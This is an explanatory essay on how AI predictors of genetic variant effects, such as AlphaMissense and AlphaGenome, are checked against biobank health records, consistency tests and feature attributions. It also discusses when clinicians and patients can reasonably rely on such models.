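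According to *An integrated, scaled approach to resolve TSC2 variants of uncertain significance*, the clinical laboratory Ambry Genetics has used AlphaMissense with thresholds set specifically for *TSC2* and added the resulting points to those from an assay. Without an assay or other new evidence, AlphaMissense rarely resolves an uncertain variant. When Kurtovic-Kozaric and colleagues added its predictions as supporting evidence to 1,141 uncertain variants that had no computational evidence, only 56 were reclassified as likely pathogenic.

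## Checking predictions against the health of the people who carry the variants

Patients most want to know whether people with a variant become ill. Expert labels and assay results are proxies for this, but health records are the closest proxy because a diagnosis reflects everything that happens between the DNA change and the patient. That includes splicing faults, damage in tissues that no assay covered, and any compensation by the body. Records are still imperfect, because some ill people have no diagnosis and doctors sometimes record the wrong one.

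### How a biobank test works

A biobank links many people's DNA to their health records. The tests below mostly use All of Us or UK Biobank, which has about 500,000 participants. A researcher finds everyone who carries a rare variant in a gene, groups them by the predictor's score, and compares how many people in each group have the disease. For a trait such as cholesterol, the researcher compares average levels instead. If the scores are informative, people whose variants have high scores should have the disease more often.

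Most harmful variants are too rare to study one at a time, so researchers pool them. *Rare variant contribution to human disease in 281,104 UK Biobank exomes* reports 1,703 associations between genes and diseases or other yes-or-no traits, found by pooling the rare variants within each gene across 269,171 people. Tests of single variants could not detect 83% of these associations.

Results often appear as odds ratios. If 30 of 200 carriers have a disease, their odds of having it are 30 to 170. If 3,000 of 100,000 other people have it, their odds are 3,000 to 97,000. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, or about 5.7. A ratio of 1 means that carriers have the same odds as everyone else.

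### Which predictors best match people's traits

Tabet, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking computational variant effect predictors by their ability to infer human traits*, used UK Biobank to rank 24 predictors. They took 140 gene-trait links from earlier studies, covering 99 genes, and looked at missense variants with a frequency below 0.1% in 469,779 participants. One of the genes was *LDLR*, which helps clear cholesterol from the blood. For measured traits such as cholesterol level, they correlated each variant's score with the average level among its carriers. For yes-or-no traits, such as whether a person took the cholesterol drug atorvastatin, they measured how well the scores identified people with the trait. They resampled the participants 10,000 times to see how much chance affected the ranking.

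AlphaMissense was the best predictor, or statistically tied with the best, for 132 of the 140 pairs. Across all the pairs, it did significantly better than every other predictor except VARITY. Tabet and colleagues repeated the test on 245,400 All of Us participants and could match 116 of the pairs. AlphaMissense and REVEL were each best or tied for best on 110 of those. AlphaMissense's overall lead over REVEL, VARITY and two protein language models could have been due to chance.

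The count of 132 overstates AlphaMissense's lead, because a predictor ties for best whenever there are too few carriers to separate it from the winner. For atorvastatin use, three other predictors tied with AlphaMissense. The full rankings are more convincing because they were similar in the two biobanks, with a rank correlation of 0.75.

None of the predictors had trained on either biobank, and the participants' traits did not depend on anyone's opinion of their variants, so this test avoids much of the circularity in tests against ClinVar. However, earlier studies had used some of the predictors to find the 140 pairs, which may have favoured those predictors, though AlphaMissense was not one of them. The test compared only how predictors rank variants, so a laboratory could use it to choose a predictor, but not to decide which scores should count as evidence of harm.

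Scores may also reflect how severely a variant affects people. *Investigating the sources of variable impact of pathogenic variants*, a biobank study of inherited metabolic conditions, reports that scores from ESM1b, one of the two language models, correlated with a continuous range of clinical features.

### Checking the consortium's classifications

Tejura and colleagues used data from about 400,000 All of Us participants to check the evidence behind their own classifications. They included a gene only if one damaged copy can cause a disease that health records can identify, and if at least 40 participants fitted the disease definition and had variants in the gene. Only 17 of their 40 genes qualified.

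For each disease, they compared patients with people whose records showed no sign of that disease or any closely related condition. They adjusted the odds ratios for age and sex, and for genetic ancestry because both variants and disease rates differ between populations.

Assay evidence of harm was associated with a higher risk of disease for 14 of the 17 genes. When the consortium combined assay and predictor evidence, variants with at least one point towards "pathogenic" were associated with cancer in ten genes, and with a heart rhythm disorder, hearing loss and an inherited form of diabetes in one gene each. These results confirm that people whose variants have such evidence are ill more often as a group, but not that any one variant is classified correctly.

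The consortium also checked benign evidence from REVEL, using cancer and the gene *MSH2* as its example. With thresholds set for that gene alone, carriers of variants with benign evidence had an odds ratio for cancer of 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.07). With genome-wide thresholds, the ratio was 1.61 (0.69 to 3.78). Tejura and colleagues take this difference as support for the gene-specific thresholds, but the support is weak because the second interval includes 1 and the whole of the first interval. If the two estimates were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in four. The second interval is probably wide because REVEL's scores are high across *MSH2*, so few variants count as benign under the genome-wide thresholds and few people carry them.

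The figure of 0.98 is reassuring about the group as a whole, but some of the variants could still be harmful. If 1% of these carriers had a variant that multiplied their odds of cancer by five, and the rest had ordinary odds, the ratio for the group would be about 1.04, well inside the interval.

### AlphaGenome Atlas

Non-coding variants are harder to test in biobanks because there are many more candidates. AlphaGenome Atlas, which Google DeepMind released in September 2026, was designed partly for this problem. It holds an average of about 27,000 predictions for each of the 9 billion possible single-letter changes, according to Kahn (2026) in *Google DeepMind publishes AI-powered predictions for the effect of all 9 billion*.

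The Atlas's impact score, AVI, ranks possible variants across the genome. A score of 10 puts a variant in the top 10%, and a score of 30 puts it in the top 0.1%. About 9 million possible variants score 30 or more. The University of Exeter's *Exeter researcher pioneers AlphaGenome Atlas* explains that a higher score means a variant is more likely to cause disease, but the score does not give the probability.

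Gareth Hawkes at Exeter used the Atlas to search for rare non-coding variants that affect blood protein levels in more than 54,000 UK Biobank participants. Grouping variants by their predicted effects produced 22% more associations than the same analysis without the Atlas. In one region, this grouping reduced 526 candidate variants to four. Google DeepMind reports that in a separate analysis of body mass index, Hawkes kept only the 1% of non-coding variants with the largest predicted impact and identified 19 regions of the genome.

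A made-up example shows why a gain like this is evidence for the predictions. Suppose 1,000 people carry rare variants near a gene, and 100 of them have a variant that raises the level of a protein by one standard deviation. The average rise across all 1,000 is 0.1 standard deviations, which is about 3.2 times its standard error. Suppose a model then selects 200 of these people, including 80 of the 100 with the protein-raising variant. The average rise in this group is 0.4 standard deviations, and the ratio goes up to about 5.7. If the 200 people had been selected at random, only about 20 of them would have that variant and the ratio would drop to about 1.4, so filtering helps only if the predictions contain real information.

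The 22% gain therefore supports the predictions as a group. It concerns protein levels rather than disease. Each of the four remaining candidates would need its own experiment. Žiga Avsec, who leads Google DeepMind's genomics work, said the Atlas may be especially useful for questions involving more than one variant (Randolph and Hall, 2026, *New Google DeepMind atlas could transform our understanding of genetic diseases*).

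The Atlas has also helped to find a single variant. Laura Covill and Anne O'Donnell-Luria of the Broad Institute and their colleagues used AVI to rank variants in patients with unexplained rare diseases. In a patient with epileptic encephalopathy, a severe form of epilepsy, the ranking led them to a variant in *DNM1*, a gene strongly linked to that disease. Kahn reports that 69% of the variant's score came from splicing. AlphaGenome predicted that the variant creates a false splice site in a version of the gene found only in the brain, which would make the protein 13 amino acids longer. Earlier RNA tests were inconclusive because they used blood, where cells barely use that part of the gene. Laboratory experiments confirmed the prediction, and the variant's classification changed to likely pathogenic.

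This result confirms one prediction about one variant. The experiments tested splicing, so the conclusion that the variant caused the patient's epilepsy also depends on what doctors already knew about *DNM1*. One success also does not show how often the ranking works. On cases the researchers had already solved, AVI placed the known cause among the patient's top 50 candidates 29.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for CADD. A doctor who looked only at AVI's top 50 would still have missed the cause in about seven cases out of ten. Avsec told Kahn that AlphaGenome works well for splicing but can miss variants in enhancers, so *DNM1* was the kind of case where it is strongest.

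### Why a few healthy carriers prove little

Researchers could not have confirmed the *DNM1* prediction by waiting to see how other carriers fared, because such variants usually have very few carriers. Even several carriers may not be enough. Penetrance is the share of people with a variant who develop the disease. Suppose a variant has a penetrance of 30%, the disease affects 3% of people without it, and a biobank contains five carriers. The chance that none of the five is ill is

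0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17, or 17%.

A researcher who took five healthy carriers as proof that the variant is harmless would therefore be wrong about one in six variants like this. If the variant were harmless, the chance that all five carriers would be healthy is 0.97⁵, or 86%. Five healthy carriers are about five times as likely if the variant is harmless, which is useful evidence but not decisive. If other evidence had put the chance of harm at 80%, this result would lower it to 44%.

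Finding one ill carrier among the five would not show whether the variant is harmful either. That result would occur 36% of the time with the harmful variant and 13% of the time with a harmless one. A researcher would need nine carriers to bring the chance of seeing no illness below 5% if penetrance is 30%, and 29 carriers if it is 10%.

Pooling solves this problem for groups of variants. With 100 such variants and five carriers of each, about 150 people would be expected to be ill if all the variants were harmful and 15 if none were, a difference that chance could not explain. But if ten of the 100 were harmless, the expected number would drop only to about 137. The total varies by about ten in either direction by chance, so the test could easily miss ten wrong predictions, and it could not show which ten they were.

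### How the choice of people changes the answer

Estimates of penetrance depend heavily on who is in the study. Damaging variants in *HNF1A* cause a form of diabetes that usually begins early in life. *Reduced penetrance of MODY-associated HNF1A/HNF4A variants but not GCK variants* compares how many carriers had diabetes by the age of 40 in four groups:

| Carriers | Diabetes by age 40 | 95% confidence interval |
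|---|---|---|
| First patients diagnosed in their families | 98% | 97–99% |
| Their relatives | 86% | 83–89% |
| Patients of an American health system | 49% | 25–78% |
| UK Biobank participants | 32% | 17–55% |

The first group's figure is high largely because doctors tested these people after they developed diabetes. Relatives also share other genes and habits with the patient, which may raise their risk. UK Biobank probably has the opposite bias, since healthy people are more likely to volunteer. Kayaalp and colleagues warn that this may make their penetrance estimates slightly too low.

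*Exploring penetrance of clinically relevant variants in over 800,000 humans* points out that when someone seems healthy despite carrying a variant thought to cause disease, the sequencing or the description of the variant's effect may be wrong. Health records alone cannot distinguish these errors from incomplete penetrance.

UK Biobank's records can also miss diseases that appear later in life, because the median age of its participants is 58, according to Kayaalp and colleagues. If only half of the people who will eventually fall ill have done so, a lifetime penetrance of 30% looks like 15%, and the chance that all five carriers are healthy rises from 17% to 44%. Following the same people for longer would reveal more of the later cases.

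More time would not solve the problem of ancestry. More than 90% of UK Biobank participants have European ancestry. The study that pooled variants in 269,171 participants of European ancestry had only 11,933 of African, East Asian or South Asian ancestry, so a variant found mainly in one of those populations might have no carriers. In All of Us, more than half of the participants identify as members of racial or ethnic minorities. Tabet and colleagues found similar rankings in both biobanks, which is encouraging. But the best predictor overall could still be less accurate for some populations than for others, and a combined ranking would not show this.

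### Estimating penetrance with few carriers

Researchers can estimate penetrance without following carriers over time by comparing how common a variant is among patients and in the population:

penetrance = disease prevalence × (frequency among patients ÷ frequency in the population).

*Automated patch clamp data improve variant classification and penetrance stratification* uses this formula for Brugada syndrome, a heart rhythm disorder that affects about 1 person in 2,000. If 1 in 100 patients had a particular variant and 1 in 50,000 people in the population did, its penetrance would be (1/2,000) × 500, or 25%. But a frequency of 1 in 50,000 may reflect just two carriers in a database of 100,000 people, and a third carrier would reduce the estimate to 17%. The study pooled the counts for variants with similar evidence to get steadier estimates, so these also describe groups of variants.

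Another approach uses information from related variants to improve each variant's estimate. *Structural Evaluation of RYR2-CPVT Missense Variants and Continuous Bayesian Estimates* starts from the average penetrance of variants in *RYR2*, another heart rhythm gene, and adjusts it using each variant's own carriers. Suppose the starting estimate is 30% and carries as much weight as ten people, three ill and seven well. Five healthy carriers would then lower the estimate to 3 out of 15, or 20%, whereas a simple count would give 0%. The drawback is that an unusual variant will look more ordinary than it is. If researchers base the starting estimate on a predictor's score, they also cannot use the result to test that predictor.

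Machine learning can extract more information from each carrier's medical record. Forrest, Vy and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning-based penetrance of genetic variants*, trained models for ten diseases on the health records of 1,347,298 people. They applied the models to a separate group of people with DNA data and used the resulting probabilities to estimate the penetrance of 1,648 rare variants in 31 genes.

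Suppose none of five carriers has been diagnosed with the disease, but a model gives them probabilities of having it of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, based on their test results and symptoms. Counting diagnoses gives a penetrance of 0%, while averaging the probabilities gives 40%. Averaging can detect early or mild disease that a yes-or-no diagnosis misses. However, the sample is still only five people, and some of their symptoms may have nothing to do with the variant.

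Forrest and colleagues found that their estimates were highest for variants already labelled pathogenic and for those that destroy a gene's product. The estimates were also associated with clinical outcomes and with laboratory measurements of function. The laboratory measurements are probably the most independent check, because the models learned from health records and the clinical outcomes come from the same kind of records. A more demanding test would be to follow people who are still healthy and see whether those with high-risk variants become ill more often. Mount Sinai, the New York health system that announced the work, says the team plans to do this.

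## Finding errors without knowing the right answer

For most of the 9 billion possible single-letter changes, nobody has an assay result, a clinical label or a carrier's health record. Researchers can still catch some wrong predictions by comparing a model's outputs with each other or with another model's, or by checking which letters the model relied on.

### Two answers that cannot both be right

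Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, imagine a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. Nobody could have checked that figure in 2023. But Argentina can't win without getting through the group stage, so if the model gave it a 40% chance of getting through, at least one of the two figures would be wrong. The checker only has to know how the questions are related. Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing.

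Fluri and his co-authors first tried this approach on chess, where programs outplay everyone and no person can say whether a particular evaluation is right. If a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating or reflecting the board should not change its evaluation. The team rotated or reflected 200,000 such positions and compared the evaluations of Leela Chess Zero, a leading program, on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). The evaluations differed by more than 0.05 for 20.2% of the positions and by more than 0.5 for 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then put the chance at 0% once Black had played it. Letting the program search eight times as many moves before each evaluation reduced the failures only three- to sevenfold.

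Language models did much worse. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but the sum was off by more than 0.2 for 10.9% of GPT-4's pairs and 52.6% of GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5 also made bail decisions from 1,560 suspects' records. In 78 cases (5%), it denied bail and then changed its decision in the suspect's favour when the team made the criminal record worse. A checker can sometimes find errors by repeating the question. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes named different winners when asked about the same legal dispute twice.

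### Newer models and harder tests

In 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini still failed the test of opposites for more than half of the pairs that Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, gave it. By October 2026, leading models passed simple checks almost every time, so Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, used a harder one. A model reads some reports about whether a textile plant will close, and has to work out how careful each newspaper is from its record. In separate conversations, it then estimates the chance of closure, the chance that one of the newspapers is careful, and the chance of closure if that newspaper is careful or careless. The correct answers fit together like this:

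0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

On questions of this kind, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answer differed from the one implied by its other answers by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. In all seven models tested, very inconsistent answers had two to five times the error of consistent ones. But the test does not show which answer to correct. For every model, the implied answer was closer to the truth than the direct one in fewer than half of the cases.

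Consistent answers can also be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, point out that a forecaster that is certain every share price will rise by exactly 150% never contradicts itself. Across the 15 models they tested on share prices, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This relationship may not hold if developers start training for consistency. A model that answers 50% to everything passes several of the tests that Paleka and colleagues used, and when they adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy one test, its accuracy did not reliably improve. Passing one test may also not help a model pass others. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a forecaster reduced one measure of its contradictions by 15% overall but made its answers about opposites 46% worse.

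Consistency tests miss some errors. *Metamorphic Testing of a Deep Learning based Forecaster* (2019) describes an experiment in which 19 such tests caught 29 of the 44 bugs planted in a forecasting program.

### Reading DNA from the other strand

DNA has two strands that run in opposite directions, with A always opposite T and C opposite G. A stretch that reads AACG on one strand therefore reads CGTT on the other. Both describe the same piece of DNA, so a model that predicts whether it is a promoter should give the same answer for both. If the model predicts a value for each position, the researcher has to reverse one set of outputs before comparing the two.

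Ma (2025), in *Reverse-Complement Consistency for DNA Language Models*, ran this test on three models and 18 classification tasks. Even after training on sequences from both strands, the models changed their answer for 4% to 15% of sequences, depending on the model and the type of task. In a yes-or-no task, one of two conflicting answers must be wrong, so a model that gives conflicting answers for 15% of sequences is wrong at least 7.5% of the time, averaged over the two strands. A researcher can calculate this minimum without knowing any of the correct answers.

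Passing the test is much less informative, because developers can build models to pass it. Avsec and colleagues explain that AlphaGenome's training included sequences reversed in this way, so the model has learned to treat the two strands alike. Averaging the predictions for the two strands guarantees a perfect result, however bad those predictions are.

In one of Ma's comparisons, the more accurate model was also the less consistent one. One version of Nucleotide Transformer was trained on both strands, and another was trained with a penalty for disagreement between its predictions for the two strands. The version with the penalty explained 49% of the variation in gene activity, compared with 44% for the other, but its predictions for the two strands were less correlated (0.93 versus 0.96).

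The test does not apply to questions whose answer should change when the sequence is reversed, such as which strand a gene is on. Ma found that penalising disagreement made models worse at that task.

### Swapping the reference and altered letters

If changing a C to a T halves a gene's activity, changing that T back to a C should double it. The variant with a score of −0.69 should therefore score +0.69 when the researcher swaps the two sequences.

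For models like AlphaGenome, checking that the score changes sign when the two sequences are swapped reveals almost nothing about whether the predictions are right. The score is the logarithm of one output minus the logarithm of the other, so swapping them always reverses the sign. A program that assigned each sequence an arbitrary positive number would pass. A failure would probably mean a programming mistake, such as looking up the wrong position in the genome.

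The test is more informative for predictors that take the two letters as separate inputs, because their arithmetic doesn't guarantee the right result. It can also be informative for a protein language model if the existing amino acid is included in the input when the model estimates the two probabilities. If that amino acid is hidden, the sign reverses automatically.

A model that predicts no effect for any variant passes both the strand test and the swap test. To catch it, researchers need a case in which the output has to change. *Metamorphic Testing for Quality Assurance of Protein Function Prediction Tools* (2019) proposes comparing the normal form of the protein tyrosinase with a variant that causes albinism. A tool that predicts the same functions for both has missed the variant's effect. But researchers must already know what a variant does to use this test, so they can't use it for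 most variants.

### When agreement between models is evidence

Researchers can also compare one model's predictions with another's. Suppose two models each answer yes-or-no questions about variants with 90% accuracy. The value of their agreement depends on how many of their mistakes they share:

| Mistakes | How often the models agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 82% | 98.8% |
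| Half shared | 90% | 94.4% |
| All shared | 100% | 90% |

Agreement between the models is good evidence in the first row of the table, but it is worthless in the last row, where the second model only repeats the first. The models also agree more often as their agreement becomes less informative, so a high rate of agreement is not evidence by itself that they are right. In the CAGI contests, the leading predictors agreed with each other more than with the experimental results.

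Models often share mistakes because they learned from the same data. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) warn in *Position* that a model can score well by using GC content, the proportion of letters that are G or C, without recognising the sequences that control a gene. GC content predicts some regulatory measurements, so two models with different designs could both learn to rely on it. Likewise, neural networks trained on the same hospital's records might all predict that asthma makes pneumonia less dangerous. AlphaGenome's student model learned by copying its teachers, so the training itself makes them agree.

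Agreement between models is stronger evidence if they were trained on data from different laboratories, populations or kinds of experiment. Watson notes that such variation can help separate causes from accidental patterns, because a pattern caused by one hospital's procedures is unlikely to appear everywhere. But two models trained on different datasets could still share an error if both datasets came from the same flawed type of assay.

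Disagreement between models is easier to interpret than agreement. If two models give opposite answers for 12% of variants, their error rates must add up to at least 12%, so their average error rate is at least 6%. The comparison also identifies variants for which a laboratory experiment would show which model is wrong, something the comparison alone cannot do.

### Finding out which letters the model relied on

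In silico mutagenesis means changing the letters of a sequence one at a time on a computer and recording how the model's output changes. A stretch of 200 letters has 600 possible single-letter changes, so the researcher runs the model 601 times, including once on the original. If most changes make no difference but those to eight neighbouring letters sharply lower the predicted activity, the prediction depends on those eight letters. The researcher can then look them up in a catalogue of motifs, the short sequences that particular transcription factors attach to.

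Avsec and colleagues did this for one of the leukaemia mutations for which AlphaGenome had correctly predicted the effect on the gene *TAL1*. The mutation replaces a single C with the letters ACG, and the team ran in silico mutagenesis on the sequence with and without it. In the mutated sequence, the letters that mattered most to the prediction matched the motif for MYB, a transcription factor that an earlier study had linked to this mutation, so the model had apparently relied on the right letters.

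This match is convincing because the earlier study had named MYB in advance. Suppose a researcher instead takes a highlighted stretch of ten letters and searches a catalogue of 500 motifs, each six letters long. The stretch contains five runs of six letters on each strand, and each run has a 1 in 4,096 chance of matching a given motif. Even if the letters were random, the stretch would have about a 70% chance of matching at least one of the 500 motifs, compared with about a 1 in 400 chance of matching a single motif named in advance.

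In silico mutagenesis can miss important letters. If a sequence contains two copies of a binding site and either is enough, damaging one copy barely changes the prediction, so both look unimportant. The method is also slow for long sequences. It is one kind of feature attribution, which means scoring how much each part of an input contributed to the output. Other kinds compute all the scores together from the model's internal calculations. *Applying interpretable machine learning in computational biology* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to judge the resulting explanations. An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model works, and stable if similar inputs get similar explanations. The paper reports that no method does best on either measure across all datasets.

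### The case against hand-picked explanations

Zhou and colleagues argue that researchers in genomics mostly judge explanations by anecdote. They used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers published between 2010 and 2025, and checked 100 of them by hand. In 86% of the papers, the researchers used only one explanation method. In nearly half, they judged the results by whether they seemed to make sense, and in 2.8% they tested them in the laboratory. Most papers presented one to three successes without reporting how many other cases the researchers had examined.

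Zhou and colleagues trained three DNA models to predict where five transcription factors attach, then applied five explanation methods to each model. The importance scores from different methods had average rank correlations below 0.4. These low correlations overstate the disagreement, because most letters in a sequence don't matter and their ranking is mostly noise. When each method's 20 most important letters were compared, the two methods that agreed best had about 13 in common.

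The comparison with known binding sites is more worrying. For one of the models, the highlighted region typically covered more than half of the true site for CTCF, a factor with a long and distinctive motif. The typical overlap was 20% to 40% for GATA1 and MAX, and close to zero for SP1 and TBP. Even with these results, it would have been easy to pick a few examples with high overlap.

The failures for SP1 and TBP may come from the data rather than the explanation methods. SP1 binds to DNA rich in G and C, and TBP to DNA rich in A and T. Zhou and colleagues matched the sequences with and without binding sites for length and chromosome, but do not mention matching them for composition. A model could then have predicted well from the proportions of the letters alone, and an explanation that ignored the binding site would have described that model correctly. Masking the highlighted letters hardly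 changed these predictions, as we would expect if the model relied on the composition of the whole sequence.

Zhou and colleagues propose the following tests, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. Use at least three explanation methods of different kinds and report how well they agree.
2. Compare the results with random importance scores and with explanations of shuffled sequences.
3. Decide what counts as a success before looking, and report results for every test sequence.
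4. Mask the highlighted letters and see whether the prediction changes more than it does when the same number of random letters are masked. Then keep only the highlighted letters and see whether the prediction survives.
5. Repeat the tests on different kinds of sequence, such as GC-rich and AT-rich ones, and on both confident and uncertain predictions.
6. Choose cases for laboratory experiments at random from the whole range of scores, register them in advance, and report the failures.

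If the methods strongly disagree or do no better than chance, the researcher should stop there. The masking test can refute an explanation by showing that the model does not depend on the highlighted letters, but it cannot show that the prediction is correct.

### Why a convincing explanation can come with a wrong prediction

A model can rely on the right letters and still reach the wrong conclusion. It could depend on a genuine MYB site but predict that the site lowers a gene's activity when it actually raises it. Many displays of importance would not reveal this error, because they show how much each letter matters but not whether it raises or lowers activity. The model could also recognize the site correctly but wrongly predict that it has an effect in a tissue whose cells contain no MYB.

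Watson argues more generally that importance scores describe a fitted model, and describe nature only if the model has captured the real relationship. Treating a plausible explanation as proof that the model is right therefore assumes what needs to be proved. An implausible explanation can expose a mistake, but only to someone who knows enough to find it implausible, like the doctors in the asthma case. Nobody knows enough about most non-coding DNA to judge explanations this way.

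Some errors pass all of these checks. Suppose a model gets the direction of every effect right but predicts half the true size on the logarithmic scale. A variant that reduces a gene's activity to a quarter of its normal level, a score of −1.38, is then predicted to reduce it only to a half, a score of −0.69. The predictions are the same for both strands, and swapping the letters reverses the sign. In silico mutagenesis highlights the correct binding site, and masking that site removes the predicted effect. A second model trained on the same data may well agree with the first, so the only way to discover the error is to measure the RNA.

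## Deciding how far to rely on the model

Nobody will measure the RNA for most variants, but laboratories, doctors and patients still have to decide what to do about them. One option is to rely on the model, which means acting on its output without checking that output individually. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Someone has to make a decision about the variant.
2. No person can interpret the genome better than the model does.
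3. The model does better than its rivals on the available proxies, such as assays and health records.
4. Success on those proxies carries over to the variant in question.

If all four are true, following the model is the best choice available. But each of them fails for some decisions.

Some decisions can't wait. A couple may have only weeks to decide about a pregnancy, and a laboratory that can test 50 variants this month has to choose which 50. In many other cases, a doctor can order an RNA test, ask relatives for samples, or tell the patient that nobody knows. Frey told Beyer that his own experience had taught him the value of reducing uncertainty, because people can plan around good or bad news. Planning helps only if the news is correct, since a family will also plan around a wrong answer. Leaving a result uncertain is also risky, because the patient usually gets the care that their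 family history alone would justify, which may be too little if the variant is harmful.

The usual alternatives to the model are assays, relatives' medical histories and population databases. Frey was right that nobody can read raw DNA better than the model, but that is rarely the relevant comparison. Counting carriers among healthy Black Americans would have settled the question about the heart variants that the Boston laboratory misreported, without any model.

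Which model scores best depends on which proxy the researcher chooses, and even the best model may perform poorly. AlphaGenome beat the next-best model at finding harmful splicing faults among seemingly harmless missense variants, but its precision-recall score was only 0.18.

### When success on tests does not carry over

The fourth premise is usually the weakest. Cai and colleagues use the term "knowledge boundary" for the range of inputs, tasks and conditions over which a model's outputs are reliable. The model's design sets part of this boundary. For example, the protein language model ESM2 takes in only amino acids, so it cannot score a change to a single DNA letter. The training data also limit the model, because they include only what current instruments can measure and what researchers have chosen to study. Cai and colleagues compare learning from such data to deciphering an extinct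 language, because no speaker is left to confirm the grammar.

Very rare variants, unfamiliar cell types and under-represented ancestries are likely to fall near or outside the boundary. Suppose 90% of the variants in a test come from well-studied populations, where a model is right 95% of the time, and the other 10% come from populations where it is right 75% of the time. The published accuracy would be 93%, which is an error rate of 7%, but the error rate for a patient from the second group would be 25%.

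A model's output may not show when a prediction is unreliable. AlphaGenome 2 returns a prediction for an unfamiliar cell type when given its profile, even if the cells resemble none in its training data. Cai and colleagues note that AI agents now run such models as tools, so a score may reach a researcher through software that also has no information about where the model fails. They want developers to publish each model's limits in a standard form that people and agents can use.

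Doubt about whether a case falls within the model's reliable range is a reason to give its score less weight, but not always to ignore it, because the other evidence is often worse for the same patients. If a population is missing from the databases, the frequencies of its variants are also unknown, and a weak prediction may be more informative than anything else the doctor has. It is hard to work out how much weight the score should still get.

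### Reliance and trust

People often speak of trusting a model, but most philosophers think that trust involves more than reliance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, someone who relies on an alarm clock may be disappointed when it breaks, but not betrayed. They could be betrayed by a friend who had promised to wake them. Annette Baier explained the difference by saying that when we trust people, we count on their goodwill. In Richard Holton's account, relying on something only requires planning around it, which a person can do while having doubts.

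Hatherley, in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, applies this distinction and concludes that medical AI can be reliable but not trustworthy. Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, objects that this conclusion does not follow on every philosophical account of trust. Some accounts define trusting someone as simply judging that the risk of relying on them is low, and a well-tested model could meet that standard. Whichever account is right, a model has no obligations to a patient, so if a prediction is wrong, a person has to find the patient and correct it.

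Patients therefore need laboratories and doctors they can trust. A doctor should tell the patient when a computer prediction determined the result, how likely the prediction is to be wrong, and what the options are. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) recommends that medical software rank several suitable treatments instead of naming one, so that patients can choose according to their own values.

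Clinicians need a probability that applies to patients like theirs, and a list of what the model cannot detect. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, add that doctors should be able to judge whether an output is reasonable. In genetics, doctors cannot judge this from the sequence, but they can judge whether the patient's symptoms match those linked to the gene.

The clinician's knowledge of the system also matters. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, describe a robot for exploring sites contaminated with radiation, whose screen might label an object "door, 100%". A novice may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will look again. Whether the output leads to a reliable belief therefore depends on the user. A clinician who doesn't know AlphaMissense's limits could make the novice's mistake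 with its label "likely pathogenic".

Regulators need evidence that the system works for a stated purpose, and enough information about its design to know where errors might come from. Schmidt and Blatt call this information a "construction model". It lists the main design choices, the problems the developers expect and what they have done about them. Most doctors and patients could not evaluate such a document, so Schmidt and Blatt argue that independent certifiers should evaluate it for them.

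### Accuracy without an explanation

Philosophers and doctors also disagree about whether anyone should rely on a model whose workings nobody can explain. In 2019, the philosopher Alex London argued that demonstrated accuracy can be enough. He pointed out that medicine already works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they are still unsure how lithium affects mood. Plausible explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false.

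Under London's argument, doctors should use an unexplained system only for the specific tasks on which it has proved accurate. Its developers should test it on several datasets, then compare it with standard care in trials that measure outcomes important to patients. The evidence for AlphaGenome so far comes from assays, databases and biobanks, so the argument does not yet support using it to make decisions about patients. Aspirin is also easier to evaluate than a variant score, because patients soon know whether their headache has gone, whereas a patient wrongly told that a variant is harmless may not find out for 20 years.

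London also argues that the neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk correctly predicted who would die under standard care. The mistake, in his view, would have been to use that prediction to decide who needed care. He recommends using the system only for the question it was tested on. This is good advice, but someone still has to notice that the two questions differ, which is easier when they can see how the model works.

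Durán and Jongsma reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They argue that explanations only move the problem, because a program that explains a model is itself a program that the doctor must have reasons to believe. The conflicting results from different explanation methods in genomics support them on this point. Their alternative is computational reliabilism, the view that a doctor is justified in believing a result if the process behind it gives correct results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from four sources:

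- **Verification and validation:** comparing outputs with known solutions and with experiments.
- **Robustness analysis:** finding out whether a result reflects something real or is an artefact of the model.
- **Track record:** the history of successful and failed uses.
- **Expert knowledge:** the judgement of people who know the field.

Durán and Jongsma are most interested in expert knowledge, because medicine relies heavily on it. For variant predictions it is probably the weakest of the four. Experts can judge whether an assay was suitable or a test was fair, but they cannot look at a score for a non-coding variant and say that it seems wrong. The decision to rely on a prediction therefore has to depend mostly on validation.

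Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) criticise this view in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. They point out that people tend to overestimate the reliability of automated advice and so may trust a system far more than it deserves. They also worry about hidden value judgements. If a program recommends chemotherapy, the doctor and patient may be unable to tell whether the recommendation puts a longer life ahead of avoiding pain.

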